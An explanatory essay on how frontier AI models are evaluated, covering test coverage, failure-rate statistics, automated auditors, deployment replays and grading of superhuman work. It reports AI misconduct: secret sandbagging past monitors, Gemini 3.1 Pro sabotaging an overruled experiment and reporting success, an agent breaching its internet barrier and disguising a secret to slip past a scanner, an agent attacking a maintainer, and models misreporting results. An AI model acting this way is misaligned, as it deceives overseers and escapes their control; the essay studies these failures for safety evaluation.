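Reviewers are likely to lose some of the evidence they now get from models' written reasoning. According to OpenAI, Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and includes less incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform secretly, it could do so without its monitors detecting it. Without any written reasoning, it can also do far more than earlier models could. In most of these tests, OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, so the results show what it can do rather than what it usually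 does.

A model's actions are harder to hide than its reasons, and a reviewer can still see an attack on the wrong machine. Subtler shortcuts are harder to spot. When peralice ran Fable 5.2 on a benchmark designed to catch cheating, the model seemed so honest that the few flags looked like mistakes by the grading program. A closer reading showed that Fable had misreported the numbers in its own code. To find this, the reviewer had to compare the model's account with what the code did, which takes longer than reading the account and requires someone who understands the code.

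## Can tests cover dangers that nobody has listed?

Even if a model takes every test honestly, the results cover only the dangers that somebody thought to test for. Nobody can calculate exactly what share of possible threats the tests cover, because that would require a complete list of the ways a model could cause harm.

### How companies choose what to test

Experts usually begin with a few broad domains, such as biological weapons or computer security, and then write threat models and tests for each. The choice of domains matters most for coverage, because a danger outside them gets no threat model or test.

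Stelling, Murray and colleagues point out in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that new laws increasingly build companies' safety frameworks into reporting requirements. If a company leaves a danger out of its framework, that danger may also be missing from the reports the law requires.

OpenAI has two different lists of dangers. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, it tracks three categories of dangerous ability. The second list is in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union.

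| Danger named as a category | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | No | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
| AI that speeds up its own improvement | Yes | No |
| Harmful manipulation of people | No | Yes |
| Loss of human control | No | Yes |

Someone may still test for a danger marked "no". Apollo Research, for example, tested Astra for deception, which is relevant to loss of control. But the differences show that a list depends on its purpose as well as on what the models can do. OpenAI explains that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently because one follows the law and the other reflects the company's own evolving practice.

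The rules for listing dangers can also exclude some of them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger counts under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Dangers have to be measurable because a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it, but this condition also excludes severe dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure. Google's framework has a similar limit, because it starts from the main *foreseeable* ways a model could cause severe harm.

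Neither of OpenAI's lists has a category for harm from many AI agents acting together, and some evidence suggests that this is a real gap. A study from April 2026, summarised on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. Testing each agent alone could miss this effect.

### Why more capable models are harder to cover

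If a model can choose among 10 tools at each step, a 5-step task allows 100,000 different sequences of tools. With 20 tools and 50 steps, there are about 10⁶⁵. These counts overstate the number of dangers, since most sequences are harmless and many are nearly identical. But testers who could once try most sequences can now try only a tiny fraction of them.

Interactions between agents multiply in a similar way. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a thousand form almost 500,000, before counting larger groups.

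More users also create more situations that the developer never set up. For example, people use a program called OpenClaw to give AI agents broad permissions and tools. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes one such agent that submitted a change to a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to get the decision reversed.

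A capable model can also find methods that its testers haven't thought of, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy. That test had a clear goal, so the Institute could recognize the model's success without having predicted its method. An unexpected method is much harder to notice when nobody has defined the harmful outcome either.

### What do 10,000 clean tests rule out?

Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of uses, and testers run *n* independent tests drawn from the same kinds of use. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

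(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. To lower that upper limit to one failure in a billion uses, testers would need to run three billion tests without a failure.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people send language models billions of queries a day. In their example, a model that fails once in a million queries and receives a million a day would fail once a day on average, and at least once on about 63% of days. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the failure. A company can tolerate a rude answer every day, but not usable instructions for a weapon.

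The 3/*n* rule also assumes that graders recognise every failure. If they catch only 60% of failures, the limit after 10,000 clean tests rises to 5 in 10,000.

The assumption that the tests resemble future use is harder to satisfy. Let *f* be the share of future uses that are unlike anything in the tests. In the worst case, the model fails in all of them, so

highest possible failure rate ≈ (1 − *f*) × 3/*n* + *f*

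If one use in a thousand is of a kind the tests don't cover, 10,000 clean tests are consistent with up to about 1.3 million failures in a billion uses. A million clean tests are still consistent with about 1 million, because more of the same tests lower the limit only for the kinds of use they cover. The true rate is probably far below this worst case, since models usually behave reasonably in new situations, but the clean tests don't prove it.

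### Forecasting rare failures

Researchers can reduce the number of tests they need by learning more from each one. A test normally records whether one answer was harmful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful answer, called its elicitation probability. If a prompt produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries, its elicitation probability is 0.1%, but a single try will almost certainly make it look safe.

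Much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that these highest values grow predictably as the number of prompts increases. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches or exceeds, then for large *n*

−ln *Q*(*n*) ≈ *c* × *n*^(−*k*)

The constants *c* and *k* come from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose one prompt in 100 reaches a probability of 0.1% and one in 1,000 reaches 1%. The left side then falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 should reach about 5%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%. A developer could then fix the problem before anyone had seen a prompt that bad.

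To check the method, the researchers had a model write many prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used small sets of these prompts to forecast the worst prompt in larger sets. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the set sizes they tried, 72% were that close.

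The average error was much larger, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. But the method's forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Forecasts that are too low are worse because they give false reassurance, while those that are too high mainly create extra work for the developer.

Angell and colleagues developed a more efficient way to measure the probability that a single prompt gets a harmful answer. They first showed why sampling one answer per prompt isn't enough. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 313 harmful requests, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them on a single try. After 10,000 tries per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

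These figures depend heavily on the AI judge that labelled the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would produce at least one flag for 63% of the requests. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the judge makes fewer such errors, at least on Olmo's answers.

To avoid sampling 10,000 answers, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity to make it less safe, then correct for the change. Suppose the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time. Each such answer from the altered model counts as one thousandth of a failure. In 500 samples, the altered model gives the answer about 50 times, which yields the correct estimate of 0.01%. Sampling the original model 500 times would most likely have produced no such answers.

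The method matched the results of direct sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but few outside testers have the access it needs. Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request in harmless-looking ways could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording is little help in predicting the result for another.

Both methods still need people to name the harmful behaviour and choose where the prompts come from. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and future prompts come from the same distribution, though they acknowledge that real attackers adapt and that users put models to new uses. Their forecasts therefore help with the 3/*n* part of the limit but not with *f*.

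### AI auditors that invent scenarios

Automated auditors are meant to reduce *f* by testing more kinds of situations. Unlike GPT-Red, the auditors that Anthropic has released build much of the scenario themselves.

A researcher using Anthropic's *Petri* writes a short instruction in ordinary language, called a "seed", about what to investigate. An AI auditor then talks to the model being tested over many turns, playing the user and simulating the tools. Other models score the conversations and pass the most worrying ones to people. In its first trial, on 14 models with 111 seeds, *Petri* brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse.

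Petri saves people from building each test environment by hand, but they still have to think of what to investigate. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds 70 seeds, including some about collusion between several agents. It reports that most of the work goes into brainstorming possible behaviours, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. The team then tests rough drafts on a few models, reads the transcripts and rewrites the seeds. *Inspect Petri*, a newer version that Meridian Labs develops with AISI's red team, comes with over 170 seeds. Real users create far more situations than that, although one seed can produce many different conversations.

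A companion tool measures a behaviour that a researcher has already named. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe its four stages:

1. **Understanding.** An AI agent reads a description of the behaviour, and any examples, and works out what to measure.
2. **Ideation.** It invents detailed scenarios that might bring out the behaviour.
3. **Rollout.** It plays the user and the tools in each scenario.
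4. **Judgment.** A judge model scores how strongly the behaviour appeared, from 1 to 10.

In a few days, the team used Bloom to build tests of four behaviours, including sabotage and self-preservation, and ran them on 16 models. To validate the tool, the team instructed models to behave in ten odd ways and compared them with the same models without the instruction. Bloom distinguished the two in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one. Because the researchers specified each behaviour in advance, these results are good evidence that Bloom can measure a behaviour, but not that it can discover one.

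The choice of AI auditor also affects the results. One model was instructed to become more and more cheerful. It scored about 6 points higher than the ordinary model when Claude Opus 4.1 ran the conversations, but only about 1 point higher when GPT-5 did. A developer using GPT-5 as the auditor might have concluded that the model barely showed the behaviour.

Invented scenarios are often variations on each other, so applying the 3/*n* rule to the total number of tests can make the limit on the failure rate too low. At one of Bloom's settings, 50 tests consist of ten scenarios with five versions each. If all 50 were independent, finding no failures would limit the failure rate to about 6%. If the five versions of each scenario always gave the same result, there would be only ten independent tests, and the limit would be about 26%.

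These auditors have helped people find new failures. Lynch and colleagues thought up situations in which an AI agent could do harm, ran them with Petri and read the transcripts themselves. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as a research agent at an AI company, objected to an experiment, but the project's leader overruled it. Gemini then secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros, so the training ran normally but had no effect, and reported success. It admitted this only when the leader asked specific questions.

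Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs of this scenario, 11 times secretly. Of the other eleven models, one interfered secretly in one of its 20 runs, and ten never did. For each of those ten, 20 runs without secret interference are still consistent with a true rate of up to 14%. The researchers refined the scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and they warn that another model's low rate may only mean that they haven't found the version that would lead it to interfere.

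A newer approach, which Anthropic calls abstractive red-teaming, automates part of the brainstorming. A program searches for categories of user requests that reliably make a model act out of character, and the search could find categories that no person would have listed. But people still have to define the intended character, and the program can only flag departures from it.

### Replaying real conversations

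Real users ask for things that no tester would think of, and developers have records of these requests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses them to test a new model:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply.
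3. Have an automated auditor search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, and count how often each kind on the list occurs.
5. After release, make the same counts in real use and compare.

OpenAI's replay of its staff's coding tasks, described in the previous section, works similarly. Because the conversations are real, models also seldom take them for tests.

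The best evidence that replays can find an unlisted failure is "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. This was the only significant new kind of misalignment Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT across the GPT-5 releases they studied. They later applied the method to GPT-5.1 and found the behaviour, so an audit before release would have warned OpenAI. They call this evidence limited because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour.

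The method has also predicted how known problems would change. For types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half between releases, replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, the replays were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same. They were more useful when a rate changed a lot, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

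The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking itself. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but real use produced 35.2, about 21 times as many. So even a failure already on the list was much more common after release than the tests had indicated. The main cause seems to be that the replay software differed from the real product. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed the difference it suspects was responsible.

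The size of a replay limits what it can find. With about 700,000 replies, Williams and colleagues calculated that their audit would reliably detect a new kind of failure only if it occurred at least 2.9 times per 100,000 replies. This is almost seven times the limit that the 3/*n* rule gives, because they assumed that the auditor might need to see a failure ten times before noticing it, and allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. A billion replies would contain over 28,000 failures at a rate just below that threshold. They also give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of containing this failure, but a billion conversations would contain about 100 of them.

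Old conversations also can't show what people will ask of a more capable model. If a new model can run a laboratory robot or manage a project for a month, its predecessor's records will contain few requests for such work. The main study left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, which are some of the settings where a capable model can do the most.

People still write the instructions for the graders and decide whether a suspicious pattern belongs on the list. The situations come from users' conversations, and mostly only the developer has records of these. Outside testers can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, but forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data.

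### A failure that appeared only in use

In 2026, OpenAI built a model that could work by itself for very long periods and gave some of its staff access to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had missed.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public website for sharing software. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the barrier that kept it off the internet, found one and submitted its work on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they reached the barrier.

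In another case, a security scanner detected a password-like code and blocked the model. The model then split the code into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together when the program ran. Each step might have looked acceptable by itself, so a test that checked one action at a time could have missed the problem.

OpenAI paused access and turned these incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews the whole task. When OpenAI replayed situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the several weeks before it published its account.

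OpenAI concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior" and that developers should start with limited, monitored use. This is good advice because such use tests the model in real situations and lets a developer add to its list of dangers before many people depend on the model. But by the 3/*n* rule, a thousand trouble-free sessions would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 in 1,000, and a few employees will not use a model in all the ways the public does.

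The approach also depends on the developer being able to notice and undo the first failure. OpenAI quickly closed the model's submission on GitHub, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. In this case, the information that spread was a useful trick for training small models.

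## How can people score work they could not do themselves?

OpenAI's staff could see immediately that a submission on GitHub broke their instructions. They would have more trouble spotting a flaw in a drug design or a negotiating strategy if the model were better at that work than they are.

Testers usually score work with an answer key, an expert judge, or a comparison with human results on the same task. Each of these methods fails at some point above expert level. Nobody can write an answer key for a question that is still unsolved. An expert who could not have found the right solution may not see what is wrong with a bad one. Human results can show that a model is better than people, but often not by how much. Ordinary benchmarks have problems too. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI reviewed eight of them in October 2026, verified one, found three flawed,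 and lacked the information to judge the other four.

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. In November 2026, the computer scientists Khanna, Putterman and Song published a fast new method for finding the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes this as a huge problem that had been open for decades. GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the main ideas, and the three researchers then verified and simplified the proof.

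### Proofs that a computer can check

This advantage is greatest in formal proof. Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which every step of a proof must follow fixed rules, so a program can accept or reject the proof. The person running the program does not have to understand the idea behind the proof.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs, with Lean versions, of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture. The conjecture concerns two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2 × 2 table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 20 × 20 table, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. The determinant can be computed without adding them all up, but mathematicians had suspected since the 1970s that the permanent has no such shortcut.

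Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains what Anthropic's model proved. Any method that computes the permanent of an *n* × *n* table by additions and multiplications needs at least

2^(*c* × (log *n*)^(4/3))

operations for large *n*, where *c* is some positive constant. A polynomial such as *n*⁵ equals 2^(5 × log₂ *n*), and (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log *n*. The permanent therefore needs more operations than any polynomial allows.

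The Lean versions of the two proofs have about 73,000 and 440,000 lines, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that an AI proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, released three days earlier, has 17.4 million. Reading that proof at one line every five seconds would take a person about 12 years of full-time work. A computer can check it instead, and Aaronson considers this kind of verification much stronger than journals normally demand. Testers can therefore verify an ability beyond anything people have done, as long as the result is a proof.

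People still have to check that the theorem in Lean is the one they meant. *AI, Math, the document-drop* (Gasarch, 2026) warns that Lean may verify a different theorem because somebody translated the intended one wrongly. For example, if a definition accidentally describes objects that do not exist, almost any statement about them is true. But the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a 199-page proof about the Riemann zeta function in October 2026, and that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

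When a model has written the Lean code, testers also need to rule out cheating. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that Lean's core has had a bug and that models exploit graders. It recommends a set of tests to run before trusting the code.

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) raises a different objection, that a Lean proof can follow another route than the written proof it is supposed to confirm. It argues that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. This matters to mathematicians who want to learn from the written argument, but much less to a tester, who only needs to know that the model can prove the theorem.

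When a result has no formal version, experts can take far longer to grade it than the model took to produce it. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers on 372 open problems. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards one of the theorems, could not read the paper on it without help from AI. Three papers that had no Lean version have since been retracted over a sign error.

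### Problems nobody has solved

Formal checkers grade the answers, but testers also need questions that are hard enough. Unsolved problems are one source, with the advantage that no model can have memorised the answers. In July 2026, Epoch AI built a benchmark from them called FrontierMath: Open Problems. Mathematicians proposed the problems, and an editorial board sorted them into four levels of importance, from "Moderately Interesting" to "Breakthrough".

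Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains how Epoch can mark answers that nobody knows. Most of the problems ask for a specific object, such as whole numbers that satisfy an equation. A program can test a proposed object even though nobody may be able to find one. Some programs accept strong evidence instead of proof. For instance, a model that can quickly factor numbers too large for any known method has probably discovered something important. Epoch runs each model four times on each problem and checks its marking programs on similar problems whose solutions are known.

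A fixed list also gives what Epoch AI calls a "denominator", the number of problems attempted. Without it, a list of successes can't show how often a model fails. OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 attempted problems, a success rate of about 9%. That is still extraordinary, and *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls frontier models superhuman at solving open problems.

The benchmark leaves out most of mathematics, because the answers to many important questions aren't objects that a program can test. Epoch also guesses that between 10% and 40% of its problems have no solution, so nobody knows the highest possible score. Epoch retires each problem once a person or a model solves it, since later solutions would not be discoveries. It therefore doesn't give models percentage scores.

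A model that fails on all of these unsolved problems could still be very dangerous, because a criminal doesn't need to do what every mathematician has failed to do. The problems can show how far a model's ability exceeds human level, but they are too hard for failure on them to support an inability argument.

### Contests between models

If two models compete at a game or a negotiation, the result shows which is better without anyone having to know the best move. The usual way to turn such results into a scale is the Elo system from chess. If *d* is model A's rating minus model B's, then

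chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A 400-point lead in Elo rating corresponds to a 91% chance of winning. The scale has no upper limit, and a chain of opponents can extend it well above human ratings. If A usually beats B and B usually beats the best human, A's rating is meaningful even if A never loses to a human.

But the formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave every prediction the same. The ratings therefore don't show what any model can do outside the contest. For example, GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1 far more often than it beat GPT-5.6. That result ranks the two defenders but doesn't show what a better attacker could do to GPT-5.6.

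Once models always beat people, direct comparison shows only the minimum size of their lead. If a model wins 100 games out of 100, its true chance of winning is probably at least 97%, which puts it about 600 Elo points ahead. The data would fit a lead of 6,000 points just as well. The rules of chess also determine who won, but a contest between two business plans needs a judge, so the test is limited by the judge's ability to compare them.

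### Results in the real world

Testers can also score work by its results, such as whether a program runs or a laboratory culture grows. They need to understand the goal but not the method, which is how the AI Security Institute could recognise GPT-6.2 Astra's success on Zero Energy.

When a task has degrees of success, testers can measure improvement on the best result so far. *INNOGYM* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scores AI agents on how much they improve on the best-known solution and how much their method differs from earlier ones.

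Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, uses the amount of computing that a researcher needs. The model receives a fixed problem in AI research and designs experiments, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, carries them out. The score is

compute multiplier = computing the best human expert used / computing the model used to reach the same result

If the expert needed 30 hours on a graphics processor and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 3. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, scored 2.3 against the best of at least two experts on each task, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there are only eight tasks. The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

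This scale works above expert level, but only up to a limit. If the expert used 30 hours and the shortest useful experiment takes 1.5, no model can score more than 20. At the current pace, the best models would reach that limit in about nine months. The trend also depends on the measure. When Sherburn scored models by their final results instead, progress had not sped up, and the doubling time was 14.6 months. The method also works only for tasks with a numerical result. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were weaker than people at some tasks that require judgment and have no such result.

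Real outcomes can be slow, expensive or too dangerous to produce. A new material may need months in a laboratory, and a business strategy may take years to succeed or fail, with much of the result due to luck.

### Epoch's test: can a model repeat a discovery it has not seen?

Testers can get a known answer at the frontier of research by using a discovery that people have made but the model has never read about. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from early 2026 in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes during training. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper.

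Each model got 3,000 hours on graphics processors and a strong existing method to improve on. It had no internet access and had to do the whole project, from ideas to experiments and analysis. Epoch then compared the improvement with that of SDPO:

share of the human gain = (model's result − existing method) / (SDPO's result − existing method)

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the gain, but its method made training much slower. With equal training time, the part of the method that followed the rules achieved 15% of the gain, and even that part seems to have come from older methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve on the existing one.

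The models' own reports made their work look better. Both models had rerun nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. If chance typically moves a score by 1 point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will average about 1.5 points too high. The transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both also described their methods at length as if they were new and useful. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves, which they could do because they had the numbers and the transcripts. A reader with only the write-ups might have concluded that both models had succeeded.

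While Epoch was finishing the study, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't mention the method when describing its work, although it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither model matched the original paper's result, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper's text. The models evidently had trouble both finding an idea and carrying it out.

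These later runs are useful, but they no longer test discovery. Once a model has been trained on the paper, a high score may come partly or wholly from memory, and testers can't tell how much of it does. A held-out discovery therefore stops working as a test of discovery once developers train on data from after its publication, in this case within months. The next test needs a new discovery, which may be easier or harder, so a model that achieves 40% of the gain on it may be no better than a predecessor that achieved 15% on the first. Testers can fix this by also testing the old model on the new discovery, if that model is still available, since neither model has been trained on it.

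Unpublished research avoids the problem for longer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions with unpublished answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who had done the original research rejected both results. Having done the same research made them ideal judges, but such judges exist only for questions that people have already answered.

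Epoch's results and TasteVal's are compatible, since a model can be better than experts at choosing the next experiment and still fail to complete a research project. The tests also differed. TasteVal gave its models a fixed problem and a coding agent, and its best model was newer than the two that had not seen SDPO.

### Experts, rubrics and AI graders

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* criticises most benchmarks of AI research for covering only narrow tasks with easily verified results. For broader work, somebody has to judge quality. The simplest approach is to average the scores of several experts, which reduces random disagreement. Averaging does not correct a mistake that all the experts share, and such mistakes become more likely when the work is beyond the abilities of all of them.

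A rubric breaks the judgment into smaller parts. *PaperBench* (2025), by Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, tests whether models can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. The team worked with the papers' authors to divide the work into 8,316 separately graded items. A grader who couldn't judge a whole project can often check whether a particular experiment ran with the right settings. But the papers' authors could help write these rubrics because they had already done the research. A rubric for work that nobody has done may reward the wrong things or give no credit to a better method.

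AI graders can apply a rubric quickly. The best one in *PaperBench* had an F1 score of 0.83 against human graders, where 1 means passing exactly the same items. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences on ordinary chat replies more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

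Agreement with people shows that an AI grader can replace them, but it can't show that the grader is right where they are wrong. If experts accept a flawed proof, a grader that also accepts it gets a better agreement score than one that finds the flaw. Goel and colleagues found that AI graders also favour models that resemble them.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) used an AI reviewer to score papers written by AI agents and concluded that the reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation". Reviews that also covered the material behind the papers revealed three kinds of failure. As in Epoch's test, graders need the code and experiment records as well as the final write-up.

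### Can debate help a weaker judge?

In a debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Each copy has a reason to point out flaws in the other's argument, so the judge doesn't have to find them. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models read a story and argued about a question on it. The judge had not read the story but could see which of the models' quotations were genuine.

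| Judge | Correct without help | Correct after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 88% |

Judges also did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. This is encouraging because more persuasive models might have misled people more.

The improvement could matter a lot. Suppose 10 of a model's 100 plans contain a hidden flaw, and a judge is equally accurate on good and bad plans. At 60% accuracy, the judge approves 58 plans, of which 4 (6.9%) are flawed. At 88%, the judge approves about 80, of which about 1 (1.5%) is flawed. But a model trying to get a bad plan approved would pick one that the judge was likely to misjudge, so the judge's average accuracy would overstate its chance of catching that plan.

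The judges in this experiment had not read the story, but they could have answered the questions if they had. A judge of superhuman work may not understand the evidence even after seeing all of it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested weaker models as judges in both situations. Debate helped them when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When the judge saw the same material as the debaters, on tasks such as mathematics and programming, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. Debate consistently beat advice from a single model assigned at random to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

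To measure a judge's accuracy, researchers need questions whose answers they know. They can use a weak judge on questions that experts can answer, which Cotra called "sandwiching" in 2021. This fairly tests whether help closes the gap between amateurs and experts. Nobody can run the same check on questions that experts can't answer either, so trusting debate there means assuming that its success on easier questions continues.

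### Which dangerous abilities leave something to check?

Finding software flaws is the clearest case of a dangerous ability that people can score at any level. A tester can run an attack on an isolated machine and see whether it works, even if they could not have written it. Epoch AI had GLM 5.3, a model with downloadable weights, study Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users and work out how to attack the unfixed versions. The model built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*.

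Other dangers are harder to score:

| Ability | What testers can check | What they can't check directly |
|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Whether an attack works on a real program | How many flaws the model has not found |
| AI research | Whether a new method improves a measured result | Whether a research direction will pay off years later |
| Persuasion | Whether a conversation changes volunteers' opinions | The effect of a long campaign on a whole society |
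| Strategy | Wins in games and simulations | Whether a plan for seizing power would work |
| Biological design | Computer predictions and experiments on harmless substitutes | Whether a new pathogen would spread and kill |

Researchers can partly measure persuasion by comparing people who talked to a model with people who didn't. But persuasion also weakens the other methods, because a very persuasive model may convince expert graders that poor work is good. Epoch's test shows that models already write misleading accounts of their results.

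Biological design is the most worrying case, because testing the finished product would create the danger that the test is meant to prevent. Testers could use a safe substitute, but it is safe because it lacks some property of the real pathogen, and whether the design works may depend on that property. Experts can compare a design with known pathogens, but they learn less from the comparison when the design is more original.

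## What evidence can replace a test that the model passes?

Once a model passes a test for a dangerous skill, its developer can no longer use that test to argue that the model is safe. In February 2025, Buck Shlegeris, whose organisation Redwood Research develops safety evaluations, told Transformer that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". He was right about some dangerous skills, but developers still argue that their models lack others.

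### Where developers still claim inability

The argument was weakening in biology within months. As its models approached the "High" threshold in June 2025, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, expanded testing and added security controls.

In computer security, the forecast was right almost to the month. OpenAI released the first model it treated as "High" in February 2026, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" on 1 September. The argument had failed before anyone demonstrated the danger. OpenAI slowed Astra's development as soon as it could no longer rule out critical abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

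The later evidence was much stronger. Experts had Astra attack a hardened browser, and it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. A perfect benchmark score would have been weaker evidence, because Astra might have learned the answers in training, but it could not have learned about flaws that nobody knew existed.

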